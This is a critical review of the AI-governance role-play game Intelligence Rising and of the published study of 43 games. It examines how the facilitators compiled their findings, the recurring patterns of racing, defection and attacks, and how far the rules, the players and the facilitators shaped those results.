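Brammer and colleagues also think that science meets the five conditions for useful role-play that Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox set out in 2020. Their main example is that scientific progress depends on policymakers, funders, academic researchers and company laboratories working together, even though they have different incentives, timelines and ethical standards. For instance, a company might want to release a new AI tool within months, while a public funder is still deciding how to assess research that uses it.

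The condition that decision-makers be in conflict fits science less well. Universities and companies compete for staff and credit, but a discovery by one often helps the others, which rarely happens in the race in Intelligence Rising. The weaker conflict may be an advantage, because if cooperation breaks down between players who have little reason to fight, the rules are less likely to be the cause.

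TSR and its partners presented the game to a general audience in a 40-minute session at SXSW London on 2 June 2026. They planned to use it to test how different timelines, incentives and priorities might clash, and to lead the audience through a live "horizon-scanning" exercise, a search for early signs of important changes. Forty minutes is too short for a full game of Intelligence Rising, so the audience probably saw a demonstration.

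The session also publicly linked TSR to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body that funds ambitious research and so makes some of the decisions that *Science 2030* is about. Helping to present a game at a festival is a much smaller commitment than using it to decide what to fund.

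## What happened in 43 games and what it can show

Most of what is known about how Intelligence Rising plays out comes from the three people who ran the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published their findings in the journal *Futures* in February 2025, having reported essentially the same ones in a preprint the previous October (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024).

They describe the game as mainly a teaching tool, but think its open-ended moves also make it useful for exploring plausible futures. Avin wrote in his survey of methods that no such tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but some can widen the range of futures that people consider. The 43 games easily meet that modest standard. The *Futures* study goes further and advises governments, for example, to prepare early for the possible nationalisation of AI companies. Such advice is reliable only to the extent that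 the games resemble the real world.

### How the facilitators compiled their findings

Avin ran 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, with some overlap. Together the games took almost 200 hours. Alexander Saeri, a researcher who had not run any of them, led the three facilitators through a structured exercise built on these questions:

1. What do decision-makers need to know about AI's role and impact over the next ten years?
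2. Which storylines, strategies and behaviours kept recurring?
3. How had running the game changed the facilitators' own views?

Each facilitator wrote a list of answers alone. In a joint session led by Saeri, they then sorted the answers into groups on a virtual whiteboard and discussed them.

The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after every game, describing what happened and ranking how strongly 11 themes had featured, such as espionage and military threats, but they did so for 17 of the 43 games. Before the exercise, Saeri gave each of them the forms from their own games as a reminder. They had also written reports for clients after about a quarter of the games, though some of these games may already have had a form. For many of the other games they had only their memories, some of them almost four years old.

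The forms could have provided counts for at least 17 games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't publish the rankings. They give nearly all their frequencies in words such as "often" and "most". They also don't report which answers two or three facilitators had written down before the joint session. They acknowledge that the facilitators had been swapping lessons for years, so even those answers would have been limited evidence of agreement.

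The preprint's executive summary calls Saeri, who led the exercise, "an independent party". Saeri was more detached than the others, but also helped to analyse the results and co-wrote the paper. The journal version more accurately calls Saeri a "non-facilitator author".

### The recurring patterns

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when research was public | Almost always |
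| Governments raced through companies that they backed or funded | Most games |
| Teams secretly broke the standards they defended in public | Most games |
| At least one team championed AI safety | Almost every game |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader reaching RTAI | "Quite a few" games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly | A few games |
| Someone broke such an agreement | Usually, where there was one |
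| China invaded Taiwan and took its chip factories, mainly to gain computing power | About a third of the most recent games |
| Someone used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

Companies spent a lot of time telling governments that safety mattered, but tended to ignore it until the end or tried to get governments to share the cost. Teams also stole each other's AI models and research secrets, which the facilitators list among the most common events. A team could lead for the whole game and then lose its advantage on the last turn because it had neglected security.

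One online game that Gruetzemacher ran shows how these patterns can combine. Quinn and Viktor Rehnberg, who played for the United States and Alphabet, described it with other players in a post listed on LessWrong. The US team spent six years of game time persuading the others to stop most research on new AI capabilities. Meanwhile, China built a large lead in cyber power. To counter it, the US team agreed to ignore some forbidden cyberweapons research by Alphabet, which took the chance to pursue AGI as well. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the American president responded with nuclear weapons. China still won through its cyber power and later deployed safe RTAI.

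### How much the rules explain

The race between companies is the least informative result. As far as the published rules show, safety research matters mainly at the final roll, so a team that plays well will race and leave safety until late. The companies' lobbying is more interesting, because no rule required them to praise safety to governments while neglecting it themselves.

The designers also built the governments' slowness into the game, through the cycle of concerns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments lagged behind in most games, and that global stability might fall from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Because of this design, the results are not evidence that real governments will fall behind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on history for that claim, and point out that social media went unregulated for over a decade.

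The players themselves were short of ideas. Even when companies were close to automating much of the workforce, some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules. The authors conclude that governments need outside experts early. But a student with half an hour and no staff would struggle to write good regulation anyway. The study leaves out the games with the policy tree, and those games might have helped to settle this. If players with better policies to choose from still fell behind, lack of ideas would be a poor explanation.

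The attacks by the losing side worried the facilitators most. They explain these attacks by arguing that a state might see a rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence, and feel justified in striking first, unless a treaty guarantees its independence. This is plausible, but the game gives players another reason to attack. On the last turn there is no retaliation to fear, and a team that does nothing loses anyway. Real leaders have to live with the consequences of a war. Their position would resemble the last turn only if they believed that a rival's AI was about to end their country's independence for good. The finding's relevance therefore depends on how likely leaders are to believe this, which the games cannot show.

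The players' account of the online game also shows that an attack can start partly by accident. Rehnberg had wanted to keep Alphabet's AGI research secret, but did not understand how secret moves worked and so did it openly. The player representing China had been thinking of anonymous cyberattacks. Gruetzemacher then privately told the player that other countries would condone military force, and the attack on Alphabet followed. The attack owed a good deal to a misunderstood rule and a remark by the facilitator, but in the study it would count as an attack by a state that feared losing the race. The published record does not show how many of the other attacks began in a similar way.

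Broken agreements are hard to interpret for a related reason. The optional defection check prompts players to consider cheating when they might not have thought of it themselves. Agreements also have several parties, and only one has to cheat for a defection to be recorded. If four teams each independently had an 80% chance of complying, all four would comply only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so "usually at least one defection" is compatible with most teams keeping their word. The check does at least reward treaties with careful verification.

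Players have other reasons to give up on a treaty. In the online game, the US team expected its agreement to freeze AI progress, but Gruetzemacher explained that companies outside the game, such as OpenAI and Sony, would carry on. That was realistic, but it also meant that the facilitator's assumptions about those companies affected whether the agreement was worth keeping.

### Why no team delayed

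The facilitators offered the choice to delay deployment in almost all games. If 40 teams had made this choice independently and none had delayed, the true rate of delay for teams like them would very probably be below about 7%, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The result is more striking because many of the players already knew about the risks of AI, and players recruited from circles that worry about those risks should be more willing to wait than most people.

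But some of the recklessness in Intelligence Rising probably comes from its being a game, in which players risk nothing. During the online game, Quinn noticed that everyone losing was far worse than a rival winning and that it would make sense to act on this, but chose not to, to keep the game fun and competitive. Quinn later wished that the rules allowed everyone to win together. A different AI game, run by another team, had a similar effect. One of its players remarked to interviewers from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) on how easily morals slide when there are material goals to achieve.

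The online game may be an exception to the study's "never". After China had won, its player decided to spend years checking the safety of its AI before fully deploying it. This may not contradict the study, since the player was being generally careful and may not have had an imminent concern. But China had no rival left to overtake it, which suggests that players are willing to wait when they don't risk falling behind, and that the others went ahead more because of competition than indifference to safety. One game is very little evidence for this, but the facilitators could easily test it by offering the same choice to teams with and without a close rival.

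### Who played and who judged

The facilitators designed the game, judged its moves, and interpreted the results as authors. They concede that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, both openly and without meaning to. They also note that all three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that full nationalisation of AI companies is acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often helps China. But facilitators made US teams pass extra checks before they could nationalise a company. The checks reflect a reasonable view of American politics, but they also made nationalisation harder for US teams, so those teams' failure to nationalise companies adds little evidence for that view.

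The players were mostly young, well educated and fairly affluent people from Europe and North America. They usually played China as a more predictable and responsible actor than the United States. The Chinese government and its technology company tended to work as one team, although the facilitator had presented them as separate. In games that China won, players had often also reduced the safety risks as far as possible. Over the years, and partly as a result, the facilitators became more accepting of China winning an AI race, especially under an agreement that lets Western states keep their autonomy.

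That is a large conclusion to draw from Western players' ideas about China. The authors say that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, and that even a confident portrayal might be inaccurate. The online game supports their doubt, because the player representing China thought afterwards that the moves had focused too much on China's influence and reputation abroad, when Chinese politicians probably care more about their own positions at home.

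American politics caused similar trouble. According to the study, elections that replaced a Democratic president with a Republican usually disrupted earlier agreements and tended to end badly for the world. The authors also found that even American players had difficulty switching from a president of one party to one of the other. They take the variety in how players portrayed Republican presidents as a sign of real uncertainty, but it could also be because players don't know many Republicans. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that the recent change of power in Washington was having the same kind of effect. This adds only a little support for the game's findings, because it is a single match noticed after the fact.

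The Taiwan result has the same weakness, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many games count as "most recent". If they mean the last 15, a third is five games. They also say that disruptions to the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and that conflict over Taiwan rarely decided the game. Players had presumably read about Taiwan's importance to the chip industry, so these invasions may mainly show what well-informed Westerners expect China to do, which is still useful to know. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification by the wargaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels that includes games meant to bring out experts' mental models of a problem. The 43 games make more sense as evidence of players' mental models than as a sample of possible futures.

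The absence of start-ups probably makes agreement look easier than it is, because four teams in one room should be able to agree more easily than the much larger number of organisations that now matter in AI. If four often fail, adding more developers is unlikely to help. But the game also leaves out courts, voters and allied governments as players, and some of these might restrain a race. The authors accept that the lack of start-ups is a gap, and the remedies they suggest include narrower games on specific risks.

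There is no known assessment of Intelligence Rising by independent wargaming or AI policy researchers. Axios wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition, but Axios reported the findings without testing them. "Validates" is too strong, because the game's designers were already alarmed when they wrote the rules. Some professional wargames address this problem with a "white cell", a person or group who judges the moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the practice but did not adopt it. They call for other teams to build and run their own AI games so that people can compare the results, which would be a better test than another 43 games with the same facilitators.

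### What came before good outcomes

Good endings usually followed cooperation between governments. Players had the best chance when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns, and signed agreements with strict verification. It also helped if the agreement promised that both democratic and non-democratic governments would survive. Last-minute negotiations usually failed.

Pausing before anyone reached AGI or CAIS also often prevented disaster, though the authors admit this may be less realistic. This is compatible with the finding that no team delayed deployment, because these players stopped before the technology was ready to deploy. But players agreed to slow down in only a few games, and they often broke those agreements. So "often" must refer to a small number of successes, unless players also paused in ways the study does not describe.

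Almost every game had a team that championed safety, so having one did not guarantee a good ending and cannot do much to distinguish the games that ended well from those that ended badly. The paper suggests that some of the players championing safety were expressing their own views, while others may have been making a cynical bid for soft power.

The way the game produces good endings is also circular. A facilitator who believes that cooperation makes AI safer may well give cooperating teams better odds on the safety roll, and the results would then show a link between cooperation and survival even if that link were weak in reality. There are good independent reasons to think the link is real, such as having more time for testing and less pressure to rush, but the games add little evidence for it.

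### Whether playing changes minds

The facilitators believed that the game can greatly change what players think about AI. They said it made radical change seem possible and made people feel free to discuss ideas that might sound too speculative at work. They also said players learned how easily other people's goals can defeat a good plan, and how much cybersecurity and computing power matter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call these impressions, formed by talking to players during games and just afterwards.

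Their most concrete observation is that players began by worrying about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and moved on to catastrophic risks. But the technology tree introduces more dangerous AI as the game goes on, so players may be changing their minds about the real world or just responding to events in the game. The designers also tell players in their briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, that the game's dynamics are "representative" of how AI will develop. Players who agree afterwards may partly be repeating what they heard at the start.

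Many players resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to take control of the future. The authors wonder whether this was realism or a failure of imagination, and cite the East India Company as a precedent. But they discuss this resistance under the heading of misconceptions, which suggests that they tended to see a change of mind as progress when it brought players closer to the authors' own views.

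Players' published accounts give a narrower picture. Quinn was unnerved by how readily the US team gave up on cooperation, and by having only two minutes to respond when the agreement collapsed. Quinn had never felt so vividly how small mistakes could lead to catastrophe. The player representing China concluded that a state that hides its intentions and makes token gestures of goodwill can beat one that is open about its good intentions. Rehnberg mostly described tactical errors and shock at the speed of China's attack. None of them reports having changed their mind about whether AI is dangerous or when it will arrive. They appear to have been familiar with AI safety already, so the game changed how real the danger felt.

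Another player's post, *AGI development role-playing game*, calls the game very entertaining and doesn't mention a change of view. The author liked it enough to write up a version for others to run, with an extra team for the AI alignment community. This is decent evidence that the game holds people's interest. But people who disliked it or learned nothing would be less likely to write about it, so even a longer list of such posts would not show what a typical player takes away.

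A study by Lara Mani and colleagues was supposed to give a better answer. Mani helped redesign the game for online play. The 2024 preprint lists the study as forthcoming. The *Futures* version no longer names it and mentions only that separate research using surveys and interviews will appear "in due course". Searches for the study's title, authors and subject have found no published version. To show a lasting effect, researchers would need to question players before the game and again some months later, and ideally compare them with people who spent the same four hours learning about AI in another way.
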